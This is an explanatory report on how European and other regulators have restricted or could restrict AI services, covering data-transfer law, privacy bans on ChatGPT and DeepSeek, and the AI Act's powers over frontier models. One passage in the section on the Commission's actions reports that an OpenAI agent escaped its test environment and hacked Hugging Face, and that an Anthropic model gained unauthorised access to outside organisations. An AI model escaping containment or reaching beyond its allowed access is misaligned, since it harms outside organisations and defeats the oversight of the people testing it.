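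OpenAI's offer of February 2025 shows the difference between processing data in Europe and only storing it there. Developers who connected their own software to its models could have eligible requests processed in Europe. For the versions of ChatGPT sold to companies and universities, OpenAI promised only to store the content there, so a model in the United States could still process a letter before it was stored in Europe. The offer did not cover ordinary consumers.

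Customers can run Anthropic's models in Europe through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and Google lets its cloud customers choose a European region for many of its own models. Other parts of the service may still involve a transfer, for example if support staff in another country open a conversation or the model sends part of it to a search engine. A hospital therefore has to ask who can see the text, as well as where the servers are.

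### Can US law reach prompts held in Europe?

Storing Anna's letter in Europe may not protect it from American law if the company holding it is subject to American courts. Section 702 applies to "electronic communication service providers", which include telephone companies, messaging services and any business that offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. In April 2024 Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, a change aimed at data centre operators.

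A company that runs a chatbot receives text over the internet and processes it for the public, so it fits this definition fairly well. So does a cloud company that hosts someone else's model. It is not publicly known whether intelligence agencies have used Section 702 to obtain chatbot conversations, because the orders are secret. Nothing in the statute limits it to data stored in the United States.

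The CLOUD Act of 2018 deals with criminal investigations. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to give American prosecutors emails stored in Dublin. The Act settled the question by requiring providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. Investigators normally need a judge to find probable cause and issue a warrant before they can read someone's messages. This makes the Act considerably less intrusive than Section 702, and it would probably fare better under the EU court's test, at least on the question of limits.

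A European subsidiary offers protection only if its American parent can't access the data. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that the American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. Some customers therefore prefer clouds that a European company runs with American software. The French company S3NS, which belongs to the defence group Thales, runs one with Google's technology.

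Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company that receives an American order for Anna's letter may therefore have to break either American or EU law. If a European subsidiary obeys such an order against the hospital's instructions, the EDPB regards the subsidiary as an independent controller and the disclosure as a transfer. Before signing the contract, the hospital must consider whether a supplier that could face such an order is reliable enough.

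### Can encryption help?

Encryption works well for storage. In March 2021 France's highest administrative court allowed Doctolib, which took bookings for Covid vaccinations, to keep using Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary, partly because a third party in France held the encryption keys. The same approach would protect a stored copy of Anna's letter.

But a language model has to read the letter to explain it. Mathematicians have found ways to compute on data that stays encrypted, but these methods are far too slow for large models. In 2020, the Board could think of no effective technical safeguard for this situation.

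Some companies now use specially designed chips instead. The letter travels to the model encrypted and becomes readable only inside a sealed part of the processor, which is meant to keep out even the company that runs the computer. Before Anna's phone sends anything, it can check which software is running in that part. Apple announced a system like this for its AI features in 2024, and WhatsApp did so in 2025.

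A provider ordered to hand over Anna's letter could then truthfully answer that it has no readable copy. But it still controls the software, which a government might order it to change for future conversations. Anna would have to rely on her phone, or on outside experts, to detect the change. These systems protect well against curious employees and hackers, but it is uncertain whether they would satisfy the EU's top court as a defence against a state.

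### What an annulment would stop

The ruling would end only the legal basis that the framework provides. A small AI company that had no other basis would have to find one or stop its transfers immediately. Everyone else would have to stop only if a regulator ordered it, and hospitals, schools and public offices are the most likely to receive an early order. They handle sensitive data, have a regulator close by and can't redesign their supplier's systems.

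The main effect on the large American chatbot companies would be higher costs. They would have to assess American law again and might have to run their models in Europe, with no access for staff elsewhere. That should be easier than it was for Meta, because Anna's conversation involves only her and a model, which the company can copy to a European data centre. The companies would need enough chips in Europe, though, and would have trouble using Europeans' chats to train models in the United States. Consumers might temporarily lose features, such as web search or a new model not yet installed in Europe. A complete withdrawal seems unlikely as long as European revenue covers the extra hardware.

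An annulment would hardly affect a company with no EU office that collects data directly and processes it on its own computers. It would not affect prompts that contain no personal data, or open-weight models that people run themselves. It would not affect DeepSeek's chatbot either, because the Commission has never adopted an adequacy decision for China for the Court to annul.

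## When have privacy regulators blocked an AI service?

Italy has blocked AI services most often. Its data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order in March 2023 that led OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT in the country for four weeks. In January 2025 it banned the Chinese company DeepSeek from handling Italians' data. South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to stop new downloads of its app for about ten weeks. The Berlin regulator tried and failed to have the app removed from the German app stores. Berlin relied only on the transfer rules, while the other regulators relied mainly on simpler duties, such as telling people what happens to their data.

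### ChatGPT in Italy

The Italian case began with press reports about a fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). For a few hours, the fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment details of a small share of subscribers. On 30 March the Garante issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

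Besides the fault, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had not shown a legal basis under the GDPR, such as consent, for training its models on that data. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

Italy's order against OpenAI did not rely on the transfer rules, even though the United States had no adequacy decision at the time. OpenAI collected Italians' data directly from California, which probably did not count as a transfer under those rules.

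The Garante could act alone because no regulator had yet recognised a European base for OpenAI. It ordered the company to stop processing data but did not specify how. OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses and refunded its Italian subscribers, but its models still contained whatever they had learned about Italians from the web. The order named only OpenAI, so Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

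On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban on condition that OpenAI make a list of changes, most of them by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. By then OpenAI had made several changes:

- It published a notice explaining which data it used for training, addressed to users and to people who had never used ChatGPT.
- It made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people in the EU a form for refusing the use of their data in training, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports.
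- It let people ask for the deletion of false statements about them, because it said it could not yet correct them.
- It asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's permission.

These were improvements, and some of them reached people far outside Italy. Christakis, the Grenoble law professor who criticised Berlin's case against DeepSeek, argues in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. But they were mostly notices and forms. OpenAI did not have to retrain its models, and a child could get past the age check by lying.

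### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante had much less success when it tried to punish OpenAI. It fined the company €15 million in November 2024 and announced the fine that December. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had not properly informed people, had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, and had no proper age checks. OpenAI had also not run the public information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023, so the Garante ordered a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

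OpenAI challenged the fine and the campaign in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, which made Ireland the lead regulator. The Garante had opened its case lawfully a few weeks earlier, but according to the court it should have handed the case to Ireland. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision.

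The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, which it had passed on to Ireland, and that it could still punish breaches that ended before February 2024. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction. It would have split one investigation between two regulators and required a court to decide what kind of breach had occurred before knowing who was entitled to investigate it. Other national regulators had already sent Ireland their files on OpenAI.

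The judgment therefore does not clear OpenAI of any of the breaches. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court never examined whether the company had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI also did not ask the court to rule on the 2023 ban. After the ruling, the Garante said it had to see the court's reasons before it could consider an appeal. The reasons became available on 28 May 2026.

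The ruling makes a repeat of the 2023 ban harder. The Garante would now have to leave the matter to the Irish regulator or use the GDPR's three-month urgency procedure, which the judge mentioned as an exception. The ruling also gives an AI company under investigation a good reason to open an Irish office quickly. The EU's legislators designed the system this way, and it would matter less if the lead regulator then decided the case. But Christakis found in March 2026 that no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations in 2023.

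### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the company which data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing Italians' data, with immediate effect.

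The Garante again imposed a ban on processing, this time against DeepSeek. It objected that DeepSeek had refused to cooperate, had not explained its legal basis or properly informed users, and had no representative in the EU. It treated the storage of data in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure, and so avoided the dispute over whether DeepSeek's collection of data counts as a transfer.

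People in Italy who had already installed the DeepSeek app could keep using it after the Garante's order, and the website still opened there, since the Garante had addressed the order to DeepSeek and not to internet providers. Christakis's description of the service as "effectively excluded from the Italian market" therefore seems too strong. In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek was warning Italian users clearly enough that its answers could be wrong. It closed the case around the end of the year, after the company promised better warnings in Italian, which suggests that Italians could still reach the service.

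The Garante's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, more than a year after it began. OpenAI had wanted to return and negotiated within days. DeepSeek at first denied that the law applied to it and had less to lose, because its website kept working.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began questioning DeepSeek at about the same time, but the company cooperated there. It admitted it had not fully taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched. The Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while making improvements, and the company stopped new downloads on 15 February 2025. The website and already installed apps continued to work.

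The Commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without asking for consent or disclosing this in its privacy policy. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company related to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It had given users no way to opt out of having their prompts used for training and had not checked whether users were under 14.

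DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine on 10 April. It also added a way for users to opt out of training, an age check and a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April. The Commission recommended that the company delete the prompts it had already passed on.

The South Korean case changed DeepSeek's conduct more than any other case against the company, but DeepSeek continued to store Koreans' conversations in China. The Commission had objected mainly to undisclosed sharing with other companies, which DeepSeek could end without moving its servers.

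### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, wrote to DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 and asked it to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek refused. Kamp did not fine the company because she could not have collected the money in China, according to Matussek, in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*.

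On 27 June Kamp reported the DeepSeek app as illegal content to the Irish subsidiaries of Apple and Google that run the two app stores, and asked them to consider blocking it in Germany. She had coordinated this with the regulators of three other German states and informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in Germany. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* noted that regulators normally punish GDPR violations with fines and that a block would be new.

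The app was still available in August. Google said that it did not intend to remove it, and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. In its report for 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection writes that both companies refused. The Commissioner planned to use the stores' own complaints procedures, which Article 20 of the DSA requires. If that failed, it could go to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21. Neither step would let it compel the stores, because these bodies' decisions are not binding.

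Kamp had used Article 16 of the DSA, which lets anyone tell a hosting service that it carries illegal content. Under this article, a regulator's notice has the same legal force as a customer's. The app store has to consider it carefully and tell the sender its decision, but it is free to refuse.

App stores face pressure to act because they can become liable. A hosting service is generally not liable for what others publish on it, but it can be if it knows that something is illegal and does nothing. Under Article 16(3), a notice establishes this knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Specialists disagree about whether the transfer rules cover DeepSeek's data collection, so Apple and Google ran little risk by keeping the app in their stores.

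A court or public authority issues an order under Article 9 of the DSA. The order must give reasons, name its legal basis, state the territory it covers and explain how the recipient can challenge it. The recipient must report back on what it has done. Christakis considers this the proper instrument for removing an app. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, he objects that notices leave Apple and Google to judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one member state and remain acceptable in another.

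He proposes that regulators use the GDPR's own powers against companies that cooperate or have a base in the EU, and issue an Article 9 order only as a last resort against uncooperative companies with no EU base.

This would be fairer than Berlin's approach because a court could review the decision. But Article 9 only sets out what an order must contain, and the power to issue one has to come from another law. The GDPR's corrective powers are aimed at organisations that handle the data, and an app store does not handle DeepSeek's chats. A regulator would probably need a national law that lets it, or a court, give orders to the store.

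It is also hard to say which companies count as uncooperative. DeepSeek rejected the Garante's authority in January 2025 and Berlin's request in May, but it changed its practices in South Korea in April and appointed an EU representative in May. The Irish regulator also lists DeepSeek among the companies whose AI it has supervised.

The DSA also lets authorities ask a court to block an online platform, but only as a last resort and if a very high threshold is met, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe could block X over Grok scandal but probably won't* explains. That power is for platforms that break the DSA, so it would be of little use against a chatbot that breaks only the GDPR.

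### Which rules the blocks rested on

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, banned the American company behind the virtual-friend chatbot Replika from processing Italians' data in February 2023, before it acted against ChatGPT. In October 2025 it imposed the same ban on the operator of Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people.

| Case | Main legal grounds | Transfer rules? | Outcome |
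|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, February 2023 | Legal basis, transparency, children | No | Ban suspended on conditions in June 2023, then a €5 million fine in 2025 |
| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | Legal basis, transparency, accuracy, children | No | Back after four weeks with changes. Court annulled the later fine |
| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | Refusal to cooperate, legal basis, transparency, security | No, but storage in China counted as a security breach | Ban still in force in March 2026, website reachable |
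| DeepSeek, South Korea, February 2025 | Consent, transparency, children | Partly | Downloads resumed after ten weeks with changes |
| DeepSeek, Germany, June 2025 | Transfers to China | Yes, alone | Apple and Google refused, so no block |
| Clothoff, Italy, October 2025 | Use of people's images without a legal basis, transparency, children | No | Temporary ban during an investigation |

Regulators restricted an AI service in five of these six cases. All five involved transparency and a missing legal basis or consent, and four involved children. Transfers abroad played a direct part in only one of the five, in South Korea. The sixth case, which rested on transfers alone, did not lead to a block. This is a small sample, and four of the five restrictions come from the Garante, which has been much more willing than other European regulators to use urgent bans.

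Regulators have good reasons to block AI services over basic privacy failings rather than data transfers. They can quickly see that a chatbot lacks an adequate privacy notice or age check. To show that Chinese or American law gives too little protection, they need expert evidence, and the TikTok inquiry lasted three and a half years. A missing legal basis also affects everything the service does with personal data, not only its transfers.

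The legal grounds regulators chose also help explain why the restrictions on ChatGPT in Italy and on DeepSeek in South Korea ended within weeks. OpenAI could write a notice and build a form within a month, and DeepSeek could cut off one contractor, but neither company could have changed its country's surveillance laws. A ban based on those laws would be much harder to lift, unless the company could keep the data out of its government's reach.

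### Launches delayed after talks with the Irish regulator

Most large AI companies now have their European base in Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission (DPC) prefers to intervene before a product reaches the public. It can do this without issuing an order, and the companies usually present the result as their own decision.

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, in the EU in mid-June 2023. The DPC said that it had not received a detailed briefing or the risk assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of data, and Google postponed the launch. Bard arrived on 13 July, two months after it had become available in 180 countries and territories. Before the EU launch, Google gave users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to report to the DPC after three months.

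Meta's delay was much longer. The company wanted to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe, and relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 after talks with the DPC. It then said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe because the assistant would be second-rate without local data.

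The DPC got Meta to agree to pause training on Europeans' data, but it did not order Meta to halt the assistant, as Euronews (2025) wrote. Meta itself linked the launch to the training. In March 2025, a limited version of the assistant reached Europe without having been trained on Europeans' data, which shows that Meta could have offered it earlier.

Meta began training in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and measures to remove identifying details. Christakis counts this as a success for the regulator. However, McCann FitzGerald points out that the DPC had not approved Meta's processing or found it compliant when the pause ended.

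X, the social network formerly called Twitter, had been using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok since 7 May 2024. According to The Journal, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said that X had refused to stop using the posts or to postpone the next version of Grok. After talks failed, the DPC went to the Irish High Court in August under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask for an urgent order to suspend or prohibit processing. It was the first time a lead regulator had used such a power against an AI company.

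On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August (DPC, 2024). On 4 September the court struck out the case without deciding it, because X had made the commitment permanent. Grok remained available in Europe throughout, and so did the next version. The settlement left the wider legal question open, and in April 2025 the DPC began a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

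None of these three cases depended on data transfers to the United States. The DPC, like the Garante, was concerned with the legal basis for training and what people knew about it. Its September 2026 report on its supervision of AI has the same emphasis. *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (DPC, 2026) says the DPC dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) says 72% of the decisions its supervisors made involved transparency.

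The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this work a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". A company voluntarily describes a planned product, and the supervisors read its risk assessment and recommend changes before launch. Formal inquiries are separate. Most of the contacts ended in recommendations, but the DPC says it will intervene urgently if a company doesn't deal with the risks. In May 2026 a deputy commissioner said that AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's contacts with companies, and that 79% of those concerned generative AI (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

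The approach probably prevents some harm that a fine years later could not undo. But it takes place in private, and the main account of its results comes from the regulator, which entered its AI strategy for an international privacy award in 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company delayed a product because of the DPC, because of another EU law, or because the product wasn't ready. A recommendation sets no binding precedent for other companies, and a user who disagrees with it has no decision to challenge.

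The latest example dates from 4 December 2026. The DPC (2026) said that several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that AI agents could read once users gave them access to email or messaging accounts. People who had written to those users would probably never have known. After talks with the DPC, the companies promised not to do this. The agents can still launch, and the DPC did not name the companies.

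## Could a foreign frontier model be blocked on safety grounds?

A foreign frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, could be blocked on safety grounds under EU law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict or withdraw such a model, and to fine the company if it refuses. By early December 2026 the Commission had not restricted any model and had only sent AI companies requests for information.

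The power to block a foreign model on safety grounds comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024, which covers the dangers of AI models and products as well as their use of data. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add other models to the category. Makers of models in this category must test them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

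The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are the products built around models. ChatGPT is a system, and the models behind it are general-purpose models. This distinction became more important in July 2026, when the EU amended the Act. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) gives the Commission new powers over systems and postpones many rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. It does not change the procedure for models (Articles 88 to 94), the fines for their makers (Article 101) or the procedure for unsafe systems (Article 79).

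### From an alert to a recall

An advisory panel of independent scientists can start the procedure. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under Article 90 of the Act (European Commission online text), it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so a full panel needs 31 votes.

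The Commission can act on an alert but does not have to, and it can act without one. It can also respond to a complaint from a company that has built a product on the model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the form for such complaints, which the Commission published on 31 July 2026.

A request for information has the lowest threshold. Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission ask for the documents that the Act requires companies to keep, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the company has to answer.

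Testing the model is a bigger step. Article 92, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office do this if the company's information was not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, especially after an alert. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access may include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every level of access that the company gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers tried. The company can object if it thinks an outside expert is not independent.

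The Commission can then ask for measures under Article 93, in the European Commission's text, whenever they are "necessary and appropriate":

- It can ask a company to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation and appointing a representative in the EU.
- It can ask for measures that reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.
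- It can ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Read literally, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before demanding a safety fix, but attaches no further condition to demanding its withdrawal. The EU courts would probably not allow a withdrawal demand without an evaluation, because EU measures must be proportionate. Without testing the model, the Commission would struggle to show that no milder measure would work.

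The Act also defines withdrawal and recall only for systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back or disabling it for those who already have it. For a model that runs only on its maker's servers, the two have much the same effect, since the company can cut off its European customers.

Before it asks for any measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the maker of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Most cases would probably end this way, much as OpenAI's 2023 dispute with the Italian privacy regulator ended in a list of agreed changes.

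### The company's defences

Companies have a right to be heard before an authority acts, except in emergencies. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) refers to Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product checks, which requires an authority to state its exact reasons and give a company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for this, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure.

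A company has more protection when it faces a fine. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents that the findings mention. Its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file unredacted, except the authorities' internal papers.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, withholding information or access, or ignoring a measure under Article 93. Although Article 93 says "request", a company that refuses can therefore be fined. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This is less than the 4% a company risks for an unlawful data transfer.

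The quickest way to stop a model is through interim measures, which the Commission can order before it opens proceedings and which can include keeping the model off the market. The Commission must show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a breach that is apparent at first sight. The new procedural rules containing this power took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

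This power may be vulnerable in court. The Commission wrote the rule itself, using its authority to settle the details of evaluations and fining procedures. The Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures, and the Commission is not allowed to use detailed rules to give itself an essentially new power.

A company can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court, and the EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A challenge does not pause the decision. The General Court's president can suspend it, but normally only to prevent serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges rarely accept that lost money is irreparable. In Ireland, TikTok won its pause largely because of costs it could not recover, so an AI company would probably find it harder to get one from the General Court.

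### What the Commission has done since August

The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It used those powers within weeks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

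Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked the laboratories how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside testers, whether they follow the testers' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, did not name the recipients. She said the security requests left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close talks with them.

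In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

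Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The companies' best argument is probably Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real organisations. The companies could answer that nobody planned for the agents to do so. The Commission could reply that it is asking about their safety practices in general, which also affect models already on sale. If the exemption did cover the incidents, the Commission would have trouble acting on the clearest warnings of danger, since laboratories find many of them before release.

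By early December, the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no measure under Article 93 and no fine. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. Four months is short compared with the TikTok inquiry, which took three and a half years. The Commission also cannot enforce the rules against models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay matters little for frontier models, because companies replace them every few months.

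### Action against the product

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that remove unsafe toys from sale, can also act against the product that people use. If an authority has reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the Act, the company has at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company fails to do so, the authority can ban the system from the national market. The other member states must then restrict it too, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months, in which case the Commission decides.

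MacCarthy and Propp (2025) point out in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* that national authorities can demand extra measures when a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous. This power covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

The 2026 amendments took most oversight of the leading chatbots away from national authorities. The AI Office alone now supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its model, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Exceptions include regulated products such as medical devices, and systems used in critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. A Spanish authority that thinks ChatGPT is unsafe must ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will. The Spanish authority keeps its power over, for example, a tutoring app that a Spanish company has built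 on an American model.

The AI Office received all the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can order a company to withdraw a system after notifying the national authorities affected. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, though not on a company in its role as a model maker. If there is a serious risk and nothing else works, the 2019 regulation lets it require internet companies to restrict access to a website, which is the closest the Act comes to allowing a service block.

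Only a few of the Act's rules for systems currently apply to a general chatbot, because most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. A chatbot must not engage in prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation, and must meet certain transparency duties. Since 2 December 2026 the prohibitions have also covered systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The maker of a general system must take "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. None of these rules fits well with the fear that a model could help someone build a weapon, so regulators would have to use the procedure for models.

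### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Commission gave ChatGPT the "very large" label under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. It was the first chatbot to receive the label, according to Digital Journal's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The label is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess every year whether they contribute to dangers such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, reduce those dangers and pay for an independent audit. The Commission supervises them directly and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

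These extra duties begin four months after a company is notified, so around the end of the year for OpenAI. They apply to ChatGPT as an online service, but not to OpenAI's models when other companies build them into their own products.

The DSA allows a court to restrict access to a service temporarily, but only if the service has broken the DSA and the authorities have exhausted their other powers. The breach must also still be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The Commission would ask the regulator in the company's home country to go to court, after giving interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin, so an Irish judge would decide. The restriction lasts four weeks, and the judge can allow a limited number of extensions.

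No one has used this procedure against a chatbot. It suits a service that keeps breaking the law while people get hurt, but it would work poorly against a model that is dangerous because of what it might do.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Countries outside the EU have moved much faster to block an AI service over harm. Around the turn of 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and security.

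Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator had sent notices to X and to Grok's developer, xAI, on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective safeguards. The companies responded mainly by pointing to their tools for reporting abuse. The regulator thought this inadequate because users can report an image only after someone has made it, so it restricted access until the companies put safeguards in place.

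X had already limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, once its regulator was satisfied that X had added the required safeguards, and said it would keep monitoring them. Indonesia conditionally lifted its block on 1 February, after 22 days. X had described its measures in a letter, and the ministry would check them and could block Grok again if they failed.

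The harm was visible to anyone who looked at X, so neither government had to show that the model was dangerous in general. The companies could prevent much of the harm by changing what Grok would do. This made the blocks fairly simple to impose and lift. It is hard to say how much the two blocks contributed to the change, because regulators in Britain, the EU and elsewhere were also pressing X at the time.

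The EU did not block Grok. In January the Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA, and later in the year the EU added the ban on such images to the AI Act. The ban took almost eleven months to come into effect, but it applies to every company, so the AI Office has a rule to apply if another chatbot does the same.

### How this differs from the Schrems cases

The two routes differ on nearly every point that matters to a company or its users.

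| | Schrems route | AI Act route for models |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged? | A foreign state's surveillance laws and the remedies it offers | One model and the way its maker handles the risks |
| Who decides? | The Court of Justice strikes down the adequacy decision, then national regulators deal with each company | The Commission, subject to review by the EU courts |
| What must be proved? | That protection abroad is not essentially equivalent to the EU's | That the measure is necessary and appropriate, in practice with evidence of a breach or a systemic risk |
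| How fast is it? | 15 and 26 months in the Court, then immediate effect | Untested. At least ten working days in the normal procedure, possibly less in an emergency |
| Can the company fix the problem? | Hardly, unless it can keep the data out of the state's reach | Usually, with better safeguards or by removing a feature |

Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to apply the same test to a French model as to an American or Chinese one, and it could not withdraw all American models because of something the US government had done. An annulled adequacy decision, by contrast, affects thousands of companies at once, however well they behave.

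Schrems started both cases with a single complaint, but the AI Act gives the public no comparable way to force action against a model. Only companies that have built on a model can use the formal channel for complaints about breaches of the model rules, and the Commission can decide not to use its powers. A safety block therefore depends much more on whether the Commission wants one than the data transfer rulings did.

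EU courts are likely to review a Commission measure against a model more leniently than the Court of Justice reviewed the data transfer decisions in 2015 and 2020. In complex technical matters, EU judges usually leave the assessment to the Commission and look for clear errors, missing reasons and unfair procedure. A carefully prepared measure would therefore have a good chance of being upheld.

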